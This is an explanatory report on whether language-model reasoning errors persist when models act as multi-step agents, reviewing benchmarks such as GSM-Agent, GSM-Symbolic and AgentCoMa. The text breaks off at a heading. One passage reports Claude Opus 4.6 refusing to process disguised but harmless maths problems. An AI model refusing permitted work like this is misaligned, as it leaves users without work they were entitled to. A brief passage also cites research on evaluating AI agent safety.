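# Do language model reasoning weaknesses carry over to goal-directed agentic tasks?

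## What a reasoning weakness is, and how its carry-over to agents is tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make recognisable reasoning errors. They rely too much on the first number in a prompt, miscount, or change their answer because of an irrelevant sentence. Researchers have mostly studied these weaknesses with static tasks, in which the model gets all the information in one prompt and gives one answer. Companies now also deploy the same models as agents that search for information, write and run code, or issue refunds. In an agentic task, the model pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and seeing their results. A weakness carries over when an error the model makes on a static task also appears in its actions as an agent. Carry-over matters because static tests, which cost less to run than agent tests, could then help reveal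 agents' errors, and because a wrong action can be harder to undo than a wrong answer.

### Models, scaffolds and agents

A language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. Its output depends on its parameters, which are set during training, and on its context, which is the text it is continuing. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts.

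A language model on its own can only write text. To let it act, a programmer defines a format for commands. When the model writes a command in that format, ordinary software recognises it, runs it and adds the result to the context. This is a tool call, and the software around the model is the scaffold, or harness. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The harness builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools, keeps track of the state of the task and repeats the loop without a person steering it. This report calls the model inside an agent its base model, although elsewhere in the field the term often means a model before its final training. A trace is the full record of reasoning, actions and observations in one run.

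A common scaffold is ReAct, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in the paper of that name. The model alternates between written reasoning and an action. For factual questions they gave it three actions: search, which returns the opening sentences of a Wikipedia article; lookup, which finds the next sentence containing a given string; and finish, which submits an answer. Suppose someone asks for the birth year of the architect of the Sydney Opera House. A run might go like this:

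1. The model writes a thought: it needs the architect's name first.
2. It writes an action, a search for "Sydney Opera House".
3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the opening of the article, which names Jørn Utzon, to the context. This is the observation.
4. The model writes a second thought, that it now needs Utzon's year of birth, and searches for his name.
5. The scaffold adds the opening of that article, which contains the year 1918.
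6. The model writes the finish action with "1918", and the loop ends.

In Yao and colleagues' notation, the context at step *t* is c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), which lists the observations *o* and actions *a* so far. The model supplies a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives the probability of each possible next action. A thought is an action that adds to the context without changing anything in the outside world.

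### What counts as a reasoning error

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines a failure as a response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. This definition includes simple lack of knowledge, so a narrower one works better for studying carry-over. In the narrower sense, a model makes a reasoning error when it has the needed facts and the task is clear, but its conclusion does not follow. This excludes errors caused by facts the model never saw in training, misread instructions, such as naming the fastest flight when the user wanted the cheapest, and formatting mistakes, such as writing the right number in a form the grading program cannot parse.

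Missing information is harder to separate from bad reasoning when testing an agent. The examiner decides which facts a static prompt includes, but an agent may lack a fact because it reasoned badly about what the task requires and never looked for it.

Song and colleagues sort failures by whether the reasoning is informal (intuitive and social judgement), formal (logic and mathematics) or embodied (about the physical world). The table gives one of their examples for each main weakness.

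| Reasoning | Weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | Inflexibility | The rule of a card-sorting game changed without notice from colour to shape. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 25.1% accuracy. |
| Informal | Anchoring | After a question about whether to spend more than 87% of a budget on one item, models chose shares near 87%. |
| Informal | Theory of mind | A model recognised that a shopper did not know her crisps were mouldy, then predicted that she would report them. |
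| Formal | Reversal curse | GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. |
| Formal | Distraction | A model solved a sum about two people's ages, then failed when the problem also mentioned a father's age, which had no bearing on it. |
| Formal | Counting | A model counted three letters "a" in the sequence "a a b b a c c d a". There are four. |
| Embodied | Physical common sense | Even with the premise that a house is inside a light bulb, models answered that the bulb is not the bigger of the two. |

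Many of the examples come from models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. They illustrate kinds of error but are little evidence of which ones the models of late 2026 still make. Song and colleagues already note that GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the theory-of-mind tests that GPT-3 largely failed, though small changes in wording still cause errors.

The survey also distinguishes between fundamental weaknesses, which appear across many tasks, weaknesses specific to one area of application, and failures of robustness, where a model gets one wording right and a logically equivalent wording wrong. Robustness failures complicate studies of carry-over because turning a question into an agentic task also changes its wording. If an error appears or disappears after the conversion, the new wording may be the cause, rather than agency.

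### Recognising the same error twice

Saying that an agent repeats "the same" error requires a reliable way to identify kinds of error. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) tested this for "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a required part of a problem, then drops or misapplies it. Twelve models solved school mathematics problems in eleven languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the failures using a fixed prompt. Native speakers and two other models rated a sample of 179 solutions.

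The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The native speakers and the inspector agreed on 50.7% of the 142 wrong solutions. The expected agreement by chance was 45.7%, because the inspector labeled about two thirds of the solutions as showing collapse and the native speakers labeled a little over a third that way. So κ = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

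The raters agreed with the inspector at 0.854 to 0.932 on whether an answer was correct, but at only 0.049 to 0.348 on whether the failure was a collapse. The category still appears usable, because a second round of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.659. When Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions the humans had received, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Most of the disagreement came from the original prompt, which told the model to look for evidence of every failure type in every solution.

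Two more of Beesetty's findings bear on carry-over. Half of the failures (50.1%) showed evidence of more than one category, so the result depended largely on the order in which the classifier tried its categories. Depending on that order, collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures. The Bengali and Chinese versions of two problems had also lost a clause in translation, so the inspector recorded reasoning failures when models correctly solved the problems as translated.

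This is one category in school mathematics, and other taxonomies may do better. Still, if different prompts were used to label errors in the static task and the agentic task, the labels are weak evidence that the agent repeats the same error. Both tasks need the same definition and labelling instructions, and people should check the labels. It is safer to define the error by something a program can measure, such as how far an estimate moves towards an anchor.

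### Are answers evidence about agents?

We would expect weaknesses to carry over because the base model is the same in both settings. In the notation above, each step of a run is a single prediction from a context, as is a static task. A simple scaffold adds text and executes commands but does no reasoning. If a model miscounts a list in a prompt, we would expect it to miscount the same list when a tool returns it.

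Benchmark scores give this some support. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) searched 19 non-agentic benchmarks, containing nearly 60,000 items, for small sets of items that predict how well a model does as an agent. They fitted a regression from the chosen items to the score on each agentic benchmark, then tested it on a model they had left out. Across 14 models and four agentic benchmarks, three of them in software engineering, the average error was under 4 percentage points and the rank correlation was above 0.80.

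PACE predicts an overall score, which may not indicate which errors an agent makes, since two agents with the same score can fail in different ways. It also ranks items partly by the absolute size of their correlation with agent scores, so an item that strong agents tend to get wrong can be as useful for prediction as one they get right. An item can therefore predict agent performance without testing a skill that agents use.

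Whole benchmarks predict agent performance less well than the items PACE selected. *APTBench* (2025) reports weak, mostly negative correlations between scores on four agent benchmarks and scores on general tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics, so a general score can't be used directly as a measure of an agent's quality. This is compatible with PACE's results, because PACE chose its items for their predictive value and an unselected average may contain few such items.

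Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, make the case against inferring an agent's behaviour from answers. Their target is the practice of asking a model what it would do in a described situation. They point to four differences:

- Inputs. A questionnaire states the relevant facts in a few sentences. In their illustration, an agent would have to pick the news that its model is about to be replaced out of a stream of lunch plans, emails and a fire-safety policy.
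- Outputs. The questionnaire offers a few options, whereas an agent composes long sequences from simple actions.
- Interaction. An agent's actions change what it sees next.
- Internal processing. The scaffold adds memory and prompts for planning.

They are writing about safety, meaning what a model tends to do, and they explicitly exclude tests of what it can do. Applying their argument to reasoning errors is therefore an extension, and some of their evidence is weaker there. They point out that models change their answers when the wording changes trivially, but concede that for many capability tests, averaging over enough wordings may give an acceptable estimate. Other evidence still applies well, such as a scaffold that raised the share of o1-preview's solutions beating the median human on a set of machine-learning competition tasks from 13.6% to 59.1%. With an effect that large, a static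 score for the same model would be a poor guide to its performance with the scaffold.

### The paired comparison

Neither argument settles whether a given error carries over, but a paired comparison can, by giving one model the same problem in a static and an agentic form. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses school arithmetic problems, with the facts either in the prompt or in documents that the model has to find.

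When comparing static and agentic forms of a task, it is difficult to change only the intended factor. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 on office-style tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. In the static form, the models were given all the evidence and judged whether a proposed action was permissible. They were right in 95 to 99 of 100 cases, depending on model and scaffold. In the agentic form of the same cases, they had to collect the evidence, construct the action and submit it, and they succeeded in 28 to 52 cases.

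Lin and colleagues then ran a closer comparison, which suggests that the earlier gaps overstate the loss of judgement. They supplied the proposed action in both forms, mixed valid actions with faulty and undecidable ones, and scored only the decision. Most gaps shrank to between 5 and 22 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in its maker's own scaffold, lost 5.1 points. Part of the shrinkage must come from the scoring, because the earlier test also failed any run in which the model acted correctly before collecting the required evidence.

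Output format explains much of the remaining gap between static and agentic scores in the two most striking cases. In a shared ReAct scaffold, Claude Opus 5 scored 22.2 points lower as an agent than in the static form, but 24 of its 27 wrong agentic answers were invalid outputs, which counted as errors. GLM-5.2 scored 10.1 points higher as an agent in the same scaffold, but 23 of its 26 wrong static answers were invalid. Among valid answers, GLM-5.2 was right about 96% of the time in the static form and 85% in the agentic form, which reverses its apparent advantage as an agent.

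A paired comparison has to control for context length as well as information and format. An agent's context grows with every step and accumulates its earlier mistakes, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that models err more often after errors in their previous responses. Putting the agent's own trace into a single prompt and asking the static question there is a better control than a separate long-context benchmark. Across ten models, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found only weak correlations between static long-context benchmarks and agentic performance, and almost none for coding and tool use.

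The number of attempts also matters, since an agent can often try again while a static task allows one answer. In Yao and colleagues' fact-checking results with PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, ReAct scored 60.9% and a single chain of thought scored 56.3%. Taking the majority answer from 21 sampled chains of thought raised the static method's score to 60.4%, which removed nearly all of ReAct's lead. The way success is counted can also mislead. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs will almost certainly succeed at least once in five, but its pass^5, the probability that all five attempts succeed, is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

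### Four possible results

With these things under control, there are four ways the comparison can come out.

The error may persist in agentic tasks. For example, if a model's estimates drift towards a number in the prompt, they might also drift towards the first price the model finds in a search.

A reasoning weakness may disappear in an agentic task because tools or feedback correct it, as when a calculator removes arithmetic errors. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about scientific ideas, fits this pattern. Working as an agent helped most where single answers were close to chance, but where they were already fairly good, the gains were unreliable and many configurations did worse.

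A reasoning error may grow in an agentic task, because a wrong intermediate result can affect every later step. A model may also have the skill it needs but fail to apply it. This second possibility concerns goal-directedness, the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards the goal it was given.

An agentic task may also reveal errors that the static task could not show. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 traces from seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.5, and sorted the failures into planning actions, monitoring progress and evaluating outcomes. Monitoring failures cannot appear when a model answers only once, because it has no progress to monitor. Acting too early is another error of this kind. In Lin and colleagues' single-action tasks, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's scaffold acted before it had the required evidence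 in 38.8% of the runs in which it acted. When it collected the evidence first, it always succeeded.

The agentic form of a task can help some models and hurt others. In *MolQuest* (2026), where models work out the structure of a molecule from chemical data, Qwen3 Max scored 10.56 percentage points higher in the agentic form and GPT-5.2 scored 4.34 higher, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.11 lower and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 9.25 lower. The logs of the models that scored lower showed redundant requests and trouble combining evidence that arrived in pieces.

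They can also occur together and cancel out in the score. On questions that need several Wikipedia articles, PaLM-540B scored about the same with a chain of thought alone (29.4%) as with ReAct (27.4%). Yao and colleagues labelled 50 failures of each method by hand and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures but none of the ReAct failures. Reasoning errors rose from 16% to 47% with ReAct, and they now included a pattern specific to that method, in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. A further 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful. Beesetty's doubts about error categories apply to these labels, but the looping and the empty searches are visible in the traces themselves.

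## School arithmetic, with the facts given and with the facts to be found

School arithmetic is a useful first case because researchers have tested the same problems in static and agentic form. Most of this work uses GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of them in static form, but nobody knew how much of this came from reasoning rather than memory of published problems.

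### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. The score of Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, though GPT-4o's barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%).

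A second test added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and that of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. Putting eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, into the prompt made little difference for most models. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

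Both findings look weaker after the retests of 2026. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the changed-numbers test on 20 of the original open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They objected to treating 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a hard template produces 50 hard problems. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty:

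log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁·V + β₂·γ + u

V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty of the template. γ measures the size of the numbers in the problem by adding their base-10 logarithms. For the kiwi problem it is log 44 + log 58, or about 3.4, since numbers written as words, such as "five", don't count. A negative β₁ means a model does worse on new versions than on originals of the same difficulty.

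Without the γ term, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, where chance alone would produce about one. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals. When Długosz and colleagues added γ to account for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The effect of large numbers disappeared when the models wrote a short Python program for an interpreter to run, which is some evidence that a tool can remove a purely arithmetical weakness.

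A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, and a small drop is hard to detect with 100 templates. But Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their results with changed numbers are not significant under a different test that some critics prefer. The retest covers only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and it leaves out the irrelevant clauses.

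A replication from March 2026 does cover the clauses, using GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were never published, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, 945 of them usable. Across all 945, scores fell almost as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked each clause and judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. For example, it accepted a mention of unpaid leave in February in a problem about a later month, but rejected a mention of last month's sale price because a sensible reader might wonder which price to use. On the 117 problems with accepted clauses, scores fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

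Both experiments tested GPT-4o, so better models can't fully explain the change. Much of the original drop seems to have come from clauses that a reader could reasonably take as instructions. Using a language model to select the clauses risks circularity, because clauses that one model labels obviously irrelevant may also be easy for other models to ignore. But the second model that checked the clauses kept 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Adding an irrelevant clause to a short school problem therefore no longer looks like a reliable way to produce an error in 2026 models.

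### Harder problems in disguise

Other changes in presentation still cause trouble, at least for smaller models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguised the text of problems from the AIME, a contest for strong American school students, in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, it spelled each word backwards, wrote the problem up and down the columns of a grid, or alternated its words with those of a second problem. The prompt explained the rule for any disguise that needed decoding.

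GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text, so its loss is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Two open-weight models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Models had to decode the text as well as solve the problem, and a model that used up its limit of 32,000 tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) was counted as wrong. Some of the loss therefore comes from trouble reading letters one at a time. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 99% when the text ran back and forth along rows to 65% when it ran up and down columns.

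In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues left the text unchanged but put several unrelated problems into one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when they had already worked through others, while the closed models were less affected. This setup is closer to an agent's situation, where the context also fills up with earlier work, so the weakness could plausibly carry over. Golikov and colleagues attribute the drop to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it writes the next piece. In the open-weight models they examined, 10% to 16.5% of attention in the middle and late layers went to the earlier, irrelevant problems. They did not test whether reducing that share would restore accuracy.

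### Hiding the facts in a database

In all these tests, the facts are in the prompt, even if disguised. For GSM-Agent, Zhu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each GSM8K problem into a question and a list of facts. In one problem, the question is how many clips Natalia sold altogether, and the facts are that she sold clips to 48 friends in April and that she sold half as many clips in May. Claude then wrote a document for each fact, such as a chat in which Natalia tells her father about April and a diary entry about May.

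The documents for all the problems are in one database, so two problems about people with the same name could contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues gave such problems different dates and named any unnamed characters. They also removed the name from the text of 30% of the documents, so that an agent couldn't find everything just by searching for the person. The finished set has 7,323 problems and 32,315 documents, or about 4.4 documents per problem.

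The agent gets only the question and two tools. Search returns the five documents closest in meaning to a query. NextPage returns the next five, up to a total of 100 per query. Most models ran in a ReAct scaffold with a limit of 50 searches.

One of the prompts includes a worked example, which asks how many books Nancy had on her book cart when she started:

1. A search for "book cart" finds 12 history books, 8 romances, 5 westerns and 6 biographies, as well as the fact that half the books on the bottom section were mysteries.
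2. NextPage finds nothing more.
3. A bottom section implies a top section, so the next search is for "top section". It finds 4 poetry books.
4. The top section held 12 + 8 + 4 = 24 books. The 5 westerns and 6 biographies are half of the bottom section, which therefore held 22.
5. The answer is 24 + 22 = 46.

An agent that stopped after the first search could do every sum correctly and still answer 42, because it would not know about the poetry books. Nothing in the question indicates that they exist.

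Real runs are messier than this, as when OpenAI's o3 took 36 steps on the question "How much more did Kelly pay than Becky in May 1990?" The six relevant documents are about apples, which aren't mentioned in the question. o3 searched for ledgers, electricity bills, lunch payments, membership dues and a phone bill. It found a record of Becky's discount at step 5, then nothing useful until step 31, when a search for a coupon turned up Kelly's order slip and discount. These showed that the purchase was apples from a particular grocer, and o3 found the other three documents within four more steps.

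The table shows results for eight of the models. The last column gives the share of problems for which every relevant document appeared in the agent's search results.

| Model | Correct answers | Searches per problem | All documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7.4 | 42% |
| Grok-4 | 53% | 7.2 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% |
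| Kimi K2 | 37% | 5.4 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 1.9 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% |

Each score comes from a sample of 100 problems and has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the difference between o3 and GPT-5 is not meaningful. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about models from late 2026. Zhu and colleagues left Claude Opus out of the comparison because it often asked the user for the missing information. Asking counted as a failure here, though a person might well do the same.

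### Search or arithmetic?

Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored about 33 points lower on GSM-Agent than on the static form of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3 about 80 points lower, which puts both static scores close to 100%. The way the benchmark was built nearly guarantees high static scores. Before building the database, Zhu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each question with all its documents and threw out every problem it got wrong. This was a sensible way to remove broken problems, though it also removed those most likely to show a static weakness. GSM-Agent can therefore test whether a static strength carries over to an agent, but it is a poor test of whether a static error does.

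The published totals also suggest that at least nine tenths of GPT-5's errors came from failing to find the facts. Out of 100 problems, it got 67 right and found every document needed for 52. If it solves 95% of problems once it has all the documents, it got about 49 of those 52 right and 3 wrong, so the other 30 of its 33 errors followed an incomplete search. If it always solves problems once it has all the documents, all 33 errors followed an incomplete search.

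The same totals show that GPT-5 answered at least 15 problems correctly without all the documents. Some premises state common knowledge, so an agent doesn't need them. It may also remember the answer, because the problems are public and many of the questions are almost unchanged. This would help explain how DeepSeek-V3 got 19% right with less than one search per problem. To the extent that models did remember answers, their agentic scores overstate how well they search.

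Changing the database confirms that search matters. When Zhu and colleagues cut it to a sixteenth of its size, which removes most of the unrelated documents but leaves the arithmetic unchanged, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 25% to 54% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 38% to 62%. The search engine, which matches queries to documents, also affects scores. With the weakest of three versions, o3 fell from 68% to 56% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 38% to 23%, though Zhu and colleagues describe the effect of changing the search engine as marginal. An agent's score on GSM-Agent therefore depends partly on software that is separate from its base model. Every model failed on the same 12% of the problems, so some of the documents may be nearly impossible to find from the question.

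Weaker models sometimes failed even after finding every document they needed. In the small database, GPT-4o retrieved all the needed documents for 47% of problems but answered only 35% correctly, so in at least 12 problems out of 100 it had all the facts and still failed. Invalid answer formats account for at most 4 of those. The rest could be arithmetic errors, but GPT-4o may also have failed to recognise the right documents, since the search results mixed them with others about different people and purchases. The old weakness for irrelevant information could therefore still matter here. The static comparison would not show this, because its prompt contained only the relevant documents. Giving GPT-4o everything it had retrieved in a single prompt would help to separate the two explanations.

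When the problem statement already contains the facts, letting a model act over several steps tends to raise its mathematics score. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) compares direct answers with a ReAct-style agent that could look up documentation and run SageMath, a program for algebra and other mathematics. On 133 research-level problems, all 15 frontier models did better with the tools, by 9.7 points on average. The gains ranged from 1.5 points for Kimi K2.7 to 27.8 for Qwen 3.7-Max, which rose from 42.1% to 69.9%. The problems are much harder than GSM8K's and the models much newer than those Zhu and colleagues tested, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, these gains make it unlikely that tools and multiple steps lowered the agents' scores in GSM-Agent, and the need to find the facts is a more likely cause.

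The traces in the SageMath experiment also show differences that a final score can't capture. Strong models usually worked out a solution first and used three or four tool calls, mainly to check it. Weaker ones wrote long programs in search of an answer until they ran out of calls. The models differed more in how they recovered from a failed call than in how often calls failed. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) raises the same problem with final scores for mathematical agents generally. Its benchmark, AgenticMathBench, has separate tasks for planning, acting and using feedback, and scores the steps as well as the answer.

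### Getting agents to search better

In GSM-Agent, the models that searched most also scored highest. Zhu and colleagues tested whether making three open-weight models search more would raise their scores, telling each one to continue whenever it tried to stop.

Kimi K2 went from 5 searches per problem to 25. It found all the documents in 44% of problems, up from 24%, but its accuracy rose only from 37% to 40%. Llama 4 Maverick also found the full set more often (32% of problems, up from 17%), but its accuracy fell from 20% to 13%. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy doubled from 13% to 26%, though it needed ten times as many searches and remained far behind GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues call the overall improvement marginal.

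The extra searching therefore gave Kimi K2 and Maverick more of the facts, but the models made little use of them. This complicates the estimate for GPT-5, where missing documents explained nearly everything. Forcing a weaker model to continue also gives it a longer context, full of irrelevant documents and its own earlier guesses, and Golikov and colleagues' results suggest that open-weight models handle such contexts badly.

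Zhu and colleagues therefore looked at the kinds of searches agents made instead of how many. They sorted all the documents into 250 groups by meaning, so that grocery receipts form one group and sports statistics another. Each search is assigned to the group closest to its query, so a run becomes a path from group to group. A step is exploration if the agent reaches a group for the first time, exploitation if it stays in the same group, and a revisit if it returns to a group it had left. The revisit ratio is the share of revisits among all steps. For example, on the path A, B, A, A, C, B, the third and sixth steps are revisits, so the ratio is 2/6, or 33%.

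Models with higher revisit ratios were more accurate. The ratio was 25% for o3, 17% for GPT-5, 7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, under 1% for GPT-4o and zero for DeepSeek-V3. The suggested explanation is that a good agent learns something new and goes back to an earlier topic with a better query. For example, when o3 searched for Kelly and Becky's payments, a plain query found the discount record that a query with the word "ledger" had missed two steps earlier.

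But this is a correlation, and run length could explain it, since a revisit needs at least three steps and an agent that searches once or twice can hardly have any. When Zhu and colleagues counted only runs that reached three or more groups, the stronger models still revisited more (30% for o3, 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10% for GPT-4o), which suggests that length does not fully explain the correlation. Still, when they told Scout to keep searching, its revisit ratio rose from 4% to 35%, well above o3's, and it answered only a quarter of the problems correctly. Even in o3's own run, 20 of the 36 steps were revisits, and only two of those found a needed document.

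An experiment that adds revisits is better evidence. Zhu and colleagues gave models a Revisit tool, which works exactly like Search, and instructed them to use it to return to an earlier topic with a refined query. They compared it with a chain-of-thought prompt to reason after each search about what the model had found and what was missing.

| Model | Accuracy without help | With chain-of-thought prompt | With Revisit tool | Revisit ratio, without help and with the tool |
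|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 46% | 46% | 12%, 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19% | 31% | 46% | 0.4%, 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13% | 18% | 16% | 4%, 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 9% | 11% | 3%, 0% |

Qwen3-235B was the success, revisiting more often and more than doubling its accuracy. Kimi K2 gained as much from the prompt as from the tool. Scout's small gains were within the margin of error and came without more revisiting. Maverick got worse with both, but it also stopped putting its answers in the required format in most runs, so its scores are a poor measure of its searching.

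DeepSeek-V3 fits the revisiting explanation least well. With the Revisit tool and a similar one for exploring new topics, its accuracy rose from 19% to 42%, but its revisit ratio stayed at zero. The new tools came with longer instructions, including one to list what was missing before deciding what to do next. These instructions might help even if the agent never returns to an earlier topic. None of the remedies brought an open-weight model up to GPT-5's unaided score.

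### Choosing the facts and calculating in one prompt

An agent working on GSM-Agent has to decide which facts matter and then calculate with them. Some models struggle with this combination even when they don't have to search. Despite its name, *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of static questions, each of which needs one commonsense choice and one arithmetic operation.

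One question lists 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and asks how many items go into a cabinet for electrical equipment. The answer is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. Alazraki and colleagues also tested the two steps separately. For the commonsense step, the model had to name the electrical items. For the arithmetic step, the question named those items and the model had to count them.

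Across 61 models, the median accuracy was above 85% on each step alone. The models could do both steps of a question separately in nearly 75% of cases, but the median accuracy on the combined question was only 42%. The gap was smaller for some larger models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which did both separate steps in 90% of cases and the combined question in 73%. The gap remained in SimpleRL 32B, a model trained for reasoning by reinforcement learning, which did both separate steps in 94% of cases and the combined question in 67%.

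People did not have this difficulty. The 45 crowd-workers, who had at least a high-school education and no calculators, got 83% of the combined questions right. When the steps were asked separately, they got both right in 79% of cases. This figure is slightly lower, probably because different people answered the different parts.

The combined question seems to be hard because a model must use a judgement about the world to decide which numbers belong in a sum. Two steps are not hard in themselves, since the same kind of comparison gave an average gap of less than one point on MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic. The length of the question isn't the main problem either. When Alazraki and colleagues added the unneeded numbers to the commonsense question, most models did somewhat worse, but still much better than on the combined question. The kiwi problem required a similar judgement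 from o1-mini, that a small kiwi is still a kiwi.

Alazraki and colleagues looked for a cause inside two of the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons that contributed most to the combined question overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic step and by only 3% with those for the commonsense step. They infer that the model processes the question as pure arithmetic, without activating its commonsense knowledge. However, the combined and arithmetic questions have nearly the same wording and the same answer, while the answer to the commonsense question is a list, so the neurons for the first two would probably overlap heavily even in a model that reasons perfectly.

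Alazraki and colleagues give detailed results for 16 models, which range from 3 to 141 billion parameters and are mostly from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap may well be smaller in current models. For models of that generation, though, AgentCoMa suggests that better searching would not have fully solved the problem. An agent that found the list of tools in a database would still have had to decide that an extension cord counts as electrical and a hammer does not.

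## Measuring blocks as the whole task and as one step of a larger one

In GSM-Agent, many agents stopped searching before they had all the facts. The static form of those problems needed no searching, so the results don't show whether a model also neglects a skill it has already demonstrated. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested this with toy blocks. They measured how well a model estimates a block's height when that is its whole task, then gave it a larger task in which estimating heights is the first step.

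The model takes several steps and uses the same measuring tool in both versions, so this is not a paired comparison of a static and an agentic task. The versions differ in whether measurement is the goal or a means to a larger one.

### A world of noisy blocks

Three, four or five blocks stand on a table, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model writes some reasoning and then a single command, such as measuring block a or stacking a on b, and the environment returns the result. Each measurement is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the true height, with a standard deviation of 10% of that height. According to the prompt, measurements may be noisy, several measurements give a better idea of the height, and there is no limit on their number. The prompt does not include the size of the noise.

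Averaging *n* independent readings divides the standard deviation by √n. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation falls from 0.8 cm for one reading to 0.8/√16 = 0.2 cm for the mean of 16. The gain matters most when two blocks are close in height. Suppose a model must pick the taller of two blocks that are 8.0 and 8.5 cm tall. With one reading of each, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of √(0.8² + 0.85²), or about 1.17 cm, and the model will pick the wrong block about one time in three. With 16 readings of each, it will be wrong about 4% of the time.

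Everitt and colleagues built four larger tasks and tested the skills for each one separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Find the two tallest blocks and stack them | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower tower as tall as possible | Listing possible divisions, working out tower heights, picking the best division |
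| Plan and Execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The three above, and building a given pair of towers |
| Combined Task | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

Cognitive Effort is close to a static task, because the prompt contains all the heights and the model only has to submit an answer. Plan and Execute is the most disorderly. At each step, the environment has a 20% chance of replacing the model's action with a random one and a 20% chance of adding a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

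### Scoring the use of a skill

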